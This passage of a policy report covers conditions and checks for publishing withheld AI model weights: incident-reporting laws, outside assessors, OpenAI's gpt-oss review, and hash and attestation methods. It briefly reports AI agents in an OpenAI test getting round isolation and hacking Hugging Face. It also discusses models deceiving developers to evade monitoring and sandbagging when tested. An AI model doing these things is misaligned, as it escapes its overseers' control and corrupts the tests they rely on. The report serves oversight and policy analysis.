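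A company with many published cases may have better investigators than one with none. If outsiders count every case against the model, companies will publish fewer. A threat report is more useful for a clean-record rule if it also gives how many sessions the company searched, how it searched them and what share of planted tests it caught.

### Incident reports under state law

Two American states have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. The reporting rules in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, found in *Section 1422* (2026), take effect on January 1, 2027.

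| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after establishing, or having good reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Yearly public summary | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

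Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They use almost the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
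- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. (This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.)

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

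Most of the misuse that a clean-record rule is meant to catch falls outside these definitions. Suppose a gang uses a hosted model to break into thirty hospitals and causes $200 million of damage without injuring anyone. The developer would not have to report it, because the damage is too small. It probably would not have to report even $2 billion of damage, because the gang was directing the model. It also would not have to report the theft of the weights if nobody was hurt, although the thief could then use the model without appearing in the hosted logs.

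The laws also cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations in total. California encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require it. A model that is dangerous in one field, such as biology, may take far less computing to train.

A developer can't report an incident it hasn't found, and California's 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they identify and respond to incidents, and they can be fined for not following it. But neither law sets a minimum standard for finding incidents, so a developer with a weak search process can still comply.

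Outsiders won't see the individual reports, because both states exempt them from public-records requests. California's legislature explained that the details could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The yearly summaries will be anonymous and combine all developers, so if California reports three incidents, nobody outside the government could tell whether any of them involved the model whose weights are due for release. A summary with no incidents would be more useful, but only as evidence about the extreme events the law covers.

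The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how uncertain the definitions can be. According to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026), the AI agents responsible belonged to OpenAI, and most ran on an unreleased internal research model. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face together. Assuming nobody was hurt and the damage was below $1 billion, the break-in is a critical safety incident only if the agents deceived OpenAI to get round its controls. Lawyers could also argue about whether the test was designed to provoke that behaviour.

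A clean-record rule could also miss the same incident simply because it didn't happen in hosted use. If OpenAI later sold access to that model and a year passed without misuse, its hosted record would be clean. The rule should also count incidents during testing and internal use. These can be more relevant to open weights than the hosted record, because the model was running without its usual safeguards.

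New York's original law would have produced more useful evidence because it would have required developers to report some near misses. The New York State Senate's text covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The National Law Review lists theft of the weights, critical failures of technical controls and unauthorised use among these events. The governor signed that version in December 2025 and, on March 27, 2026, signed an amendment that replaced it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

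Both laws do help in one way, by forbidding developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that falsely announced a clean record before publishing its weights could face a penalty, at least if it had concealed a catastrophic risk. A million-dollar penalty is small for such a company, but a lawsuit by a state attorney general would be embarrassing.

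New York could also ask for more without a new law. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) allows the state's new AI oversight office to consider further reporting and publication requirements. The office could use this power to ask developers how many sessions they searched and how many planted tests they caught. It may not do so soon, since the governor announced its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

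## Independent checks that the conditions have been met

Even if New York's office asked developers how many planted tests they caught, someone would have to check the answers. For now, a developer that promises to open a model's weights usually sets the conditions, runs the tests and announces the result itself. It also has a stake in the result, because it may want the goodwill from publishing or the revenue from waiting.

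### What a credible check involves

The developer should publish its conditions before anyone knows the test results. Zhang argues that developers should also specify in advance which attackers the tests represent, including their skills, prior knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. A model may be of little use to an amateur with a weekend but very useful to a trained team with a year, so a developer that chooses the attacker after seeing the scores can usually find one who would have failed. Medical researchers and economists file similar plans before a trial so that they can't choose the most favourable analysis afterwards.

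The developer also shouldn't be able to dismiss an assessor for reaching a conclusion it dislikes. When it launches the hosted model, it could appoint an assessor for the whole release lag and deposit the fee with a third party. The fee should be fixed, because an assessor paid by the month earns more the longer the weights stay closed.

The assessor needs enough access to reach its own conclusion and the right to publish it. The developer may remove details that would help an attacker, but not the conclusion or the main reasons for it.

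The two sides may still disagree, for example over whether a test was faulty. A second assessor, also named at launch, could settle the dispute within 60 days. The weights should stay closed in the meantime. Without the time limit, a developer that preferred to keep them closed could delay release by disputing every finding in favour of it.

### What the assessor must see

| Rule | What the assessor must see | What outsiders can check without the developer's help |
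|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Launch records, if the clock starts before the public launch | The public launch date, the licence and the download |
| Successor | Both models' results on the named tests | Whether the new model is on sale, and how both hosted models score |
| Catch-up | The withheld weights, in a form it can fine-tune | How capable the open models are |
| Clean-record | Usage logs, abuse reports and the results of planted tests | Whether anyone has publicly reported serious misuse |

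A fixed delay needs almost no independent checking. A successor trigger needs it mainly when the developer ran the tests itself, but outsiders should test the old model early, while it is still available. Once xAI had redirected requests for Grok 3 and Grok 4 to a newer model, nobody could test the old ones through its API.

Checking whether a catch-up rule has been met requires testing both the open models and the withheld one. Outsiders can download and fine-tune the open models without the developer's help, but they can test the withheld model only through its hosted service, with the filters on. To let an assessor fine-tune the withheld model, the developer could send the assessor a copy of the weights, but this creates another copy that could be stolen. The developer could instead let the assessor choose the training data and run the training on the developer's own machines. The assessor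 would then need proof that it was training the withheld model.

A clean-record rule depends most on the developer's cooperation, because outsiders can't see the logs.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss, summer 2025

OpenAI let outsiders examine part of its decision to publish gpt-oss-120b, and both OpenAI and the outsiders later wrote about it. OpenAI had promised an open-weight model for the summer of 2025. In June its chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed the release because researchers had done something "unexpected and quite amazing", according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. A month later, about a week before the new launch date, he postponed it again for more safety tests and gave no new date. The Decoder's *OpenAI will debut an open-weight LLM soon and launch a browser* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Aidan Clark as saying, "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI published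 the weights on August 5 (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI had tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has technical skill, specialised data and a seven-figure computing budget, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until it refused almost none. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it expert material, including laboratory protocols to which another OpenAI model, o3, had added mistakes. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges.

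OpenAI tested whether this would bring the model to "High" capability, its term for a level that significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b beat o3 by one point on one of four in-house biology tests and scored lower on the rest. On professional-level hacking challenges it scored three points lower than o3, and it couldn't complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided. The extra training had barely improved its hacking, partly because the original model never refused those tasks. It mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as mismanaging its time. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in either field.

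OpenAI also asked whether publication would give people better biological help than existing open models did. When testing began, the main comparison was DeepSeek's R1. SecureBio, an outside assessor, found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b generally did better than R1. But two more Chinese open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out during the testing. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), these were competitive with the fine-tuned model, so publication would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

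OpenAI made that last comparison itself, after SecureBio had finished. SecureBio's own result went in the opposite direction, though only for R1. OpenAI's results were also mixed. On a new test of fixing errors in unpublished laboratory protocols, gpt-oss-120b did significantly better than all three rivals, even before the extra training. But Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rivals or give them the same tools, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models, making gpt-oss-120b look more dangerous by comparison.

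### What the reviewers changed, and what they could not check

METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang examined the fine-tuning method as outside reviewers. By OpenAI's count, they made 22 recommendations. It acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked urgent. OpenAI added training data on debugging protocols, wrote the new test of unpublished protocols, updated an old virology test and reported more clearly when the model had refused a task rather than failed it.

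OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations. One was to let the model make several attempts at every test and pick the best, which OpenAI expected to add little. Another was to estimate how far an open model could fill in answers that closed models refuse to give. The last was to stop using ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in published laboratory protocols, in deciding whether a model rated High. OpenAI replied that removing it would leave a major gap.

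METR (2025) reports that it made 17 of the recommendations, six of them urgent, and that OpenAI adopted nine. These counts don't quite match OpenAI's. Together, the two sets imply that the other two reviewers made six urgent recommendations, but those reviewers made only five in all. OpenAI may have grouped the recommendations differently, but outsiders can't tell, because nobody has published a complete list of who recommended what.

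METR considered its six urgent points at least partly addressed. Only the most important one, about what score would have made the model High, was still partly open. OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but didn't disclose them, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. The missing thresholds mattered because o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, so the verdict on gpt-oss-120b may have depended heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA. The new test of unpublished protocols is somewhat reassuring because all the models scored below OpenAI's expert threshold there too.

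METR also could not check several other things:

- It first saw a draft paper and transcripts about a different model, o4-mini. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b afterwards and published those results.
- OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain.
- OpenAI didn't ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea, or what a better-resourced group could do. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes the result for others to build on.
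- METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper. METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it asked for a review of its methods instead of independent fine-tuning because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and expertise to repeat such large experiments. That is a fair reason not to ask a small non-profit to rebuild OpenAI's training system, but it doesn't explain why the reviewers couldn't see the thresholds, which would have taken no extra resources to share.

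In an opinion piece, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a baseline that keeps changing, relied on its own framework and decided without external oversight. They also note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable open models within weeks without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI did get outside advice that improved its tests, but the reviewers could not have stopped the release.

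### Who could do the checking in late 2026

The most obvious candidate to run these checks in the United States is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. It has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for risks involving hacking, biology and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the companies that have submitted models.

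President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a voluntary federal review in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, an earlier plan had allowed 90 days, and the order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for publishing a model.

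The review doesn't seem to cover open releases. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption in August, and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes it as applying to open-weight models from American companies. The government might therefore review a withheld model before its hosted launch, when the developer can still switch it off, but not again before the weights are released. There are no published rules to settle this. In September the White House had still not released the framework it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later refused to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing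 Framework*.

Britain's AISI has similar technical skills and also works with developers by agreement. The two institutes can test an open model once its weights are released, and they tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. Private evaluators such as METR and SecureBio can examine a withheld model only if its developer gives them access.

None of these bodies can approve or block a weight release. Zhang observes that government bodies have recognised restricting open releases as one of the strongest safeguards available, but have no clear way to act on a finding that a model is too dangerous. A developer could give an assessor that power by contract, for instance by promising not to publish the weights without its signature.

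### The Illinois audits

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), signed in July 2026, is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. The requirement applies from January 1, 2028, to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models above the same computing threshold as in California and New York.

Each company must hire an auditor every year. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, though the company may make it work on the premises and forbid it to copy documents or take notes. The company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The state attorney general can seek the same penalties as under New York's law.

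The audit covers whether the developer has followed the law and its own published safety framework, but not whether a particular model is safe to open. A developer could write its release rule into the framework. The auditor would then have to check whether the developer had followed that rule, which would give a voluntary promise some legal force.

One weakness is that the audit and the disclosure of rule changes can both come after the weights are public. If a developer publishes weights in June and the auditor finds the following March that it broke its rule, the weights have been public for nine months. The developer could also change the rule first, since the law gives it 30 days to publish a change to its framework and the reasons for it. It could drop a condition on June 1, release the weights on June 2, and publish the change and its reasons at the end of the month.

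The law also requires a report on catastrophic risks whenever a large developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. A hosted launch counts as deployment. If the developer later publishes the same model's weights unchanged, the model is arguably neither new nor modified, so the developer may not have to report again when it gives up control of the model.

Finding auditors will be difficult too. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects the pool to be small, because financial auditors may lack the technical knowledge and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). Licensing could remove bad auditors, but it wouldn't by itself give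 the remaining ones the power to block a release.

### Who pays, and who may publish

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the findings. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an assessor that hopes for more work still has a reason to please the company. The same problem arises under Illinois law, because the company picks its auditor again each year. One solution is to fund assessments with fees from all large developers and have a public body assign the assessors. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering its law.

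Control over publication can matter more than money. OpenAI's published sample contract terms require assessors to get its written approval before publishing, and treat the outputs of non-public models as confidential. A withheld model may be public in hosted form, but a version with its refusals removed is not, so the results most relevant to opening the weights would probably be confidential. An assessor should therefore secure the right to publish its verdict before starting work.

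### Secret tests and short deadlines

Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a hard test about pathogens could help an attacker, and developers could train their models on it. The June order goes further and provides for classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency (Ropes & Gray, 2026). If a model passes a classified test, outsiders can't judge whether the test was any good.

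A test's pass mark is much less sensitive than its questions. METR suggests that developers share their thresholds with the public, or at least with outside reviewers, before each round of testing. A second assessor with the right clearance could examine the questions and publish an opinion on whether they measure the relevant danger.

It is easier to give an assessor enough time with a withheld model than it was with gpt-oss, which OpenAI never offered as a hosted service before publishing the weights. If the weights are released six months after the hosted launch, the assessor can start on launch day, rerun tests that gave surprising results and add new open models to the comparison as they appear. The assessor should also speak to the developer's staff. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from its models, Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, an internal critique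 and written answers, and let METR interview key employees. OpenAI's reviewers got a one-hour question session with the researchers who wrote the fine-tuning paper.

### Models that behave differently when tested

A model may do worse on purpose when it detects that someone is testing it, which researchers call sandbagging. Under a catch-up rule, sandbagging would be especially dangerous in the withheld model, because it would make open models seem to have caught up when they hadn't. If the open model sandbagged, the developer would merely wait too long.

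OpenAI has given some assessors access to its models' written reasoning, where signs of sandbagging may be visible. Fine-tuning is another check. If brief training on a few examples makes a model good at a task, the model may have had the ability all along. Neither method is certain to work. A model may not write down what it is doing, for example.

Even an honest model can have abilities that nobody found. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The assessor should therefore conclude only that the model met the stated conditions, and list what the assessment didn't cover.

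### Do checks favour large companies?

A seven-figure fine-tuning exercise is a small expense for OpenAI but could be unaffordable for a university or a start-up. If every open release required one, the companies best able to pay would include closed developers that gain from having fewer open competitors. Requiring checks only for withheld models would also be unfair, because developers that chose to wait would face a burden that rivals avoided by publishing on the first day.

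One reply is to reserve the expensive checks for models near the frontier. If several open models already do better than a small developer's model on the dangerous tasks, the developer could show this with a few ordinary tests, and outsiders could repeat them after the release. Illinois uses revenue and computing power to decide who needs an audit. This spares small companies but is a poor guide to a particular model's danger, since a ten-person company's weights can be as useful to an attacker as OpenAI's.

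The limit should therefore depend on what the model can do, even in a single field. A start-up with an unusually capable biology model would still need the full check, even if the model was weak at everything else. CAISI or AISI could do the check at public expense, so that the start-up wouldn't have to either pay for it or skip it.

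## Proving that the published weights are the ones that were tested

All these checks are worthless if the developer publishes a different model from the one the assessor tested. It could do this deliberately or by uploading the wrong file. In April 2025, Meta showed how different two versions of a model with nearly the same name can be.

### Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard

LMArena's public leaderboard ranks models by people's votes on which of two models' answers is better. When Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick, Maverick ranked second on the leaderboard, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison first assumed that the released model had earned this rank, then noticed that Meta's announcement credited the score to an "experimental chat version". LMArena published over 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models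 show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version gave longer, more formatted answers with frequent emoticons.

LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the released version, which came 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Mark Zuckerberg later said that it had been "relatively easy" for Meta's team to tune a version that could be near the top (Willison, 2025).

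The leaderboard measures what voters like, so the thirty-place gap doesn't mean the experimental version was much more capable. But if tuning a model to look better is easy, tuning one to look worse may be too. A developer that wants to publish under a catch-up rule could give the assessor a copy that does badly at hacking, then upload the real one later.

A published model can also differ from the hosted one without extra tuning. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider can save money on a hosted model, such as storing its weights at lower precision, skipping layers, shortening the context or cutting the reasoning budget. Hosted models also often have hidden instructions and filters, which aren't part of the weights.

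### Committing to a file at launch

A developer can commit itself to one exact file by publishing a cryptographic hash of the withheld weights. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 32 bytes long. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is infeasible in practice.

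A Merkle tree is convenient for hashing a large model. The developer splits the file into small blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. This takes too little time to justify skipping it. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models in secure hardware, packaged and hashed the 554 gigabytes of Moonshot's Kimi K2 in less than 14 minutes.

The procedure for a withheld model would be:

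1. On the day of the hosted launch, the developer packages the weights with the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the settings needed to run them. It publishes the package's hash and the release rule in a public log that it can't edit.
2. The assessor computes the hash of the copy it tests and includes it in the verdict.
3. When the release condition is met, the developer uploads the package privately. The assessor or the hosting site computes the hash before anyone else can download the file.
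4. After the release, anyone can download the package and compute the hash again.

The third step is necessary because, if the public discovered only after release that the hashes differed, people would already have an untested model.

The developer must also commit to only one package for each promised release. If it published hashes for five versions, it could decide later which one to call the model. It must choose the file format in advance too, because saving the same weights in another format changes the hash.

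A digital signature doesn't replace this commitment. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) proposes that publishers sign the models they upload, and Google has backed the same idea. A signature shows that a file came from its stated publisher and hasn't changed since it was signed, but a developer can also sign a model that was never tested.

Matching hashes prove that the assessor tested the file that the public can download. They don't prove that this file served the hosted model's users, since the developer could have run a different one. Under a clean-record rule, the developer might then cite ten million sessions without serious misuse that came from another model. Matching hashes also don't rule out a stronger version, because the developer can keep later versions without publishing their hashes.

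The forum post *Safety cases we can check together* proposes making a hash part of the name of every version that a developer deploys. This would address silent updates, which make it hard to tell which version of a hosted model is running. The developer would also deposit the matching weights with a third party for release on a schedule fixed in advance. The schedule could be a catch-up rule, under which the weights are released once public models are ahead on every risk that the developer tracks.

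### Testing inside secure hardware

The assessor needs the weights to compute the hash itself. If the developer won't hand them over, both sides can use a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even its owner can't look into or alter. The computer's chip signs a report, called an attestation, that identifies the program running inside.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that takes encrypted weights from the developer and encrypted questions from the auditor. The prototype hashes both, runs the test without showing either party the other's input, and publishes a signed record that links the two hashes to the score.

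The environment can also modify a model and attest that the new copy came from the original. Schnabl and colleagues did this when compressing a model and suggest that it could also work for fine-tuning. Adversarial fine-tuning changes a withheld model's weights, and therefore its hash, but the attestation would link the fine-tuned copy that the assessor tested to the unmodified file that the developer plans to publish.

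The prototype ran a very small model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, compressed to four bits per weight. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the secure environment, $2.61 on similar processors without it and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The secure test therefore cost about 48 times as much as an ordinary test on a graphics processor. It ran at 1.84 tokens a second, so one attempt at a hacking task using all 2.5 million tokens that AISI allows would take 16 days.

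Most of this overhead came from running the model without a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with secure graphics processors to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary testing. But they noted in 2025 that such hardware couldn't yet combine several graphics processors, which the largest models need.

Secure hardware can also show which weights file a provider is using to serve users. An ordinary attestation covers only what the machine loads at startup, and the weights are loaded later. Tinfoil therefore includes the Merkle root of the weights in the attested startup settings, and the operating system checks every block of weights against it as it reads them. In Tinfoil's tests, loading a model took about 80% longer, but the model then ran at full speed. Users of a withheld model could save the attested root and compare it with the published file's root months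 later.

Attestation covers only sessions on attested servers, so the developer could still send other customers to a different model. Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Song adds that attestation works only on particular graphics processors, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* proposed in 2024 that developers use such proofs to show that a fixed set of private weights achieves a stated score. This requires no trusted chip, but proving that an answer came from the model takes far more computing than generating the answer.

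Qu, Sun and colleagues worked with models the size of GPT-2 in *zkGPT*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented FlashProve, which handles the published version of Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, only about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes another system and compares it with earlier ones.

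| System | Largest model | Reported cost of proving | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per answer | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds on an ordinary processor | Yes |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | 400 billion | 72 to 94 times normal use, per graphics processor | Yes |
| Sable (November 2026) | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times normal use | No |
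| FlashProve-Next (November 2026) | 0.6 billion, with partial tests up to 30 billion | 450 seconds for the smallest model | Designed to, but the proof of this is unfinished for the fastest version |

FlashProve's overhead is already low enough for some tests. It processes about 110 tokens a second on one H100 graphics processor, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). At that rate, proving the answers to all 14,042 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, would take a day and a half if each question fits into one 1,024-token request.

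Results from the tests that matter for a dangerous model are much harder to prove. Solberg points out that a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, which is enough for the letter of a multiple-choice answer but not for a working exploit. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve's published measurements also use windows of 1,024 tokens, while a hacking attempt can involve millions of tokens.

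FlashProve and Sable both prove what an integer version of the model does, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic can give slightly different results from one run to the next. In Solberg's tests on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the integer version chose a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions. A proof about the integer version is therefore only indirect evidence about the original weights. With Sable, anyone can convert the released weights to integers and check that they match the commitment. But it isn't suitable for withheld models, because about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights.

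Song avoids the integer version by checking random samples of the hosted model's actual computation. With the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would require about 6.6 times as many samples. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM, on a 7-billion-parameter model, but its proofs contain some of the weights.

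*Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reported in November that nobody planned to deploy FlashProve at Anthropic or any other lab. For a release decision in late 2026, an assessor with its own copy of the weights was still the more practical choice, because it could compute the hash and run any test at the normal cost.

### Comparing a hosted service with the published file

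Without attestations or proofs, outsiders can still save the hosted model's replies during the release lag, give the same prompts to the published model and test whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues used a test of this kind on hosted Llama models and found that a third of the services deviated from the reference weights. The paper's own method uses one-word answers. For example, asking for a random number helps identify a model because different models give different numbers most often.

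Such a test can wrongly flag an honest developer or miss a substitution. Solberg's results allow a rough estimate of both error rates. An 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5 chose a different next token from the 16-bit original at 4.5% of positions. Suppose harmless variation in the arithmetic makes an honest service differ at 1% of positions. The tester compares one token for each of 300 independent prompts and raises an alarm if at least seven differ.

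| What the service runs | Expected differences | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The original, for every request | 3 | 3% |
| The 8-bit copy, for every request | 13.5 | 98% |
| The 8-bit copy, for one request in ten | 4 | 11% |

The test reliably catches a complete substitution but rarely catches a partial one. Detecting the one-in-ten case as reliably would take about 15,000 prompts. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) studies this kind of mixing with a 4-bit copy of Google's Gemma 2 9B and reports that its method consistently detects more substitutions than the alternatives.

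A dishonest provider can also recognise test prompts and answer only those with the right model, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns. Hidden instructions can change a hosted model's answers even if the weights are identical, so a mismatch is a reason to ask the developer for an explanation, not proof of fraud. Two models that agree on thousands of ordinary prompts may still differ in a rare skill such as writing exploits, so a behavioural match can't replace the hash.

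### When to test again

A different hash shows that something in the package has changed, but not whether the change matters. Some important changes don't affect the hash.

| Change since the test | New hash? | What the assessor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Yes | Repeat the dangerous-capability tests |
| Different precision | Yes | Compare the two versions, then repeat the full tests if they differ or if the tested version was the less precise one |
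| Better tools or agent software | No | Repeat the tests that the tools could affect |
| New licence or access terms | Only if the package includes them | Reconsider who can get the weights |

Further training is the clearest case. It made GLM-5.3 much better than GLM-5.2, so sharing a base model with a tested version doesn't justify skipping the tests. Even an update meant only to add refusals can change other behaviour.

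An assessor that tests only a compressed copy of a model could seriously underestimate the full-precision version. In the experiment by Schnabl and colleagues, the 4-bit model scored 51.4% on MMLU and the 16-bit model 58.9%, though the two also had different context sizes. Publishing a compressed copy of a model that passed at full precision is less worrying, since anyone could make that copy from the full weights.

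Two versions of a model can get similar scores and still behave differently. On a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, Solberg found that the original Qwen3-32B scored 93.9% and a version compressed to 8 bits scored 94.2%. The original began 92 answers in a step-by-step style, while the compressed version began 324 that way. Compression might also change how often a model refuses dangerous requests, so the assessor should compare refusals as well as scores.

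New tools can make a test result obsolete even if the developer does nothing. If someone publishes much better hacking software for AI agents five months into a six-month delay, both the withheld model and its open competitors may become more dangerous. The assessor should therefore repeat the most important tests with current tools shortly before release.

A new licence matters if it drops restrictions that the assessor relied on. A developer might plan to screen applicants for the weights, as Google DeepMind did for AlphaFold 3, and then decide to let anyone download them. The assessor wouldn't need to test the model again, but it would have to reconsider a verdict that assumed users would be screened.

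## Two releases held back in 2026: Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Assessors can repeat their tests before a release only if the delay is long enough, and two delays in the summer of 2026 were very short. Moonshot held back the weights of Kimi K3 for 11 days after the hosted launch, and Z.ai held back those of GLM-5.3 for 14 days. Both companies released the weights on schedule. Two government institutes tested K3's hacking skills before its weights came out, but the main outside assessments of GLM-5.3's hacking skills came weeks after people could download it.

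### Kimi K3: 11 days in July

Moonshot launched K3 as a hosted model on July 16, 2026, and scheduled the release of its weights for Monday, July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on Thursday, July 23.

On the exploit-writing test ExploitBench, K3 scored higher than GLM-5.2, which was then the best open model at hacking, but it never ran its own code on the target. The institutes also gave K3 ten attempts at the simulated corporate network that AISI had used for earlier models, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. On average, K3 reached step 17 of 32, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once. The four models that had done this in earlier tests were all closed, and the best two succeeded in six and seven out of ten attempts.

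The institutes concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, if someone directed it and gave it a way in. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because nobody was defending it, triggering alarms had no consequences, and the designers had made sure there was a route to the target.

These samples are small. No successes in 41 tries is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, and one success in ten is compatible with anything from below 1% to about 45%. Attackers can also try again. If K3's true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who makes seven independent attempts has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

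The assessment's most prominent finding is that K3 was well below the best closed models. The comparison with GLM-5.2 matters more for deciding whether to release the weights, and it shows that publishing K3 would clearly add to what attackers could already download.

K3's safeguards also didn't stop the institutes from using it to write exploits or attack the network, so anyone with an account could have gotten similar help from July 16. The delay therefore didn't keep the capability from attackers, but it preserved some control, because Moonshot could still have closed their accounts or added filters until July 27.

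### Could the assessment have changed the release?

The assessment could in principle have affected the release, since its results came out four days before the weights. But neither institute had the power to block the release, and Moonshot had announced a date without setting a test that K3 had to pass first. On July 25, two days after the assessment, Hugging Face's page for K3 still showed a countdown to July 27.

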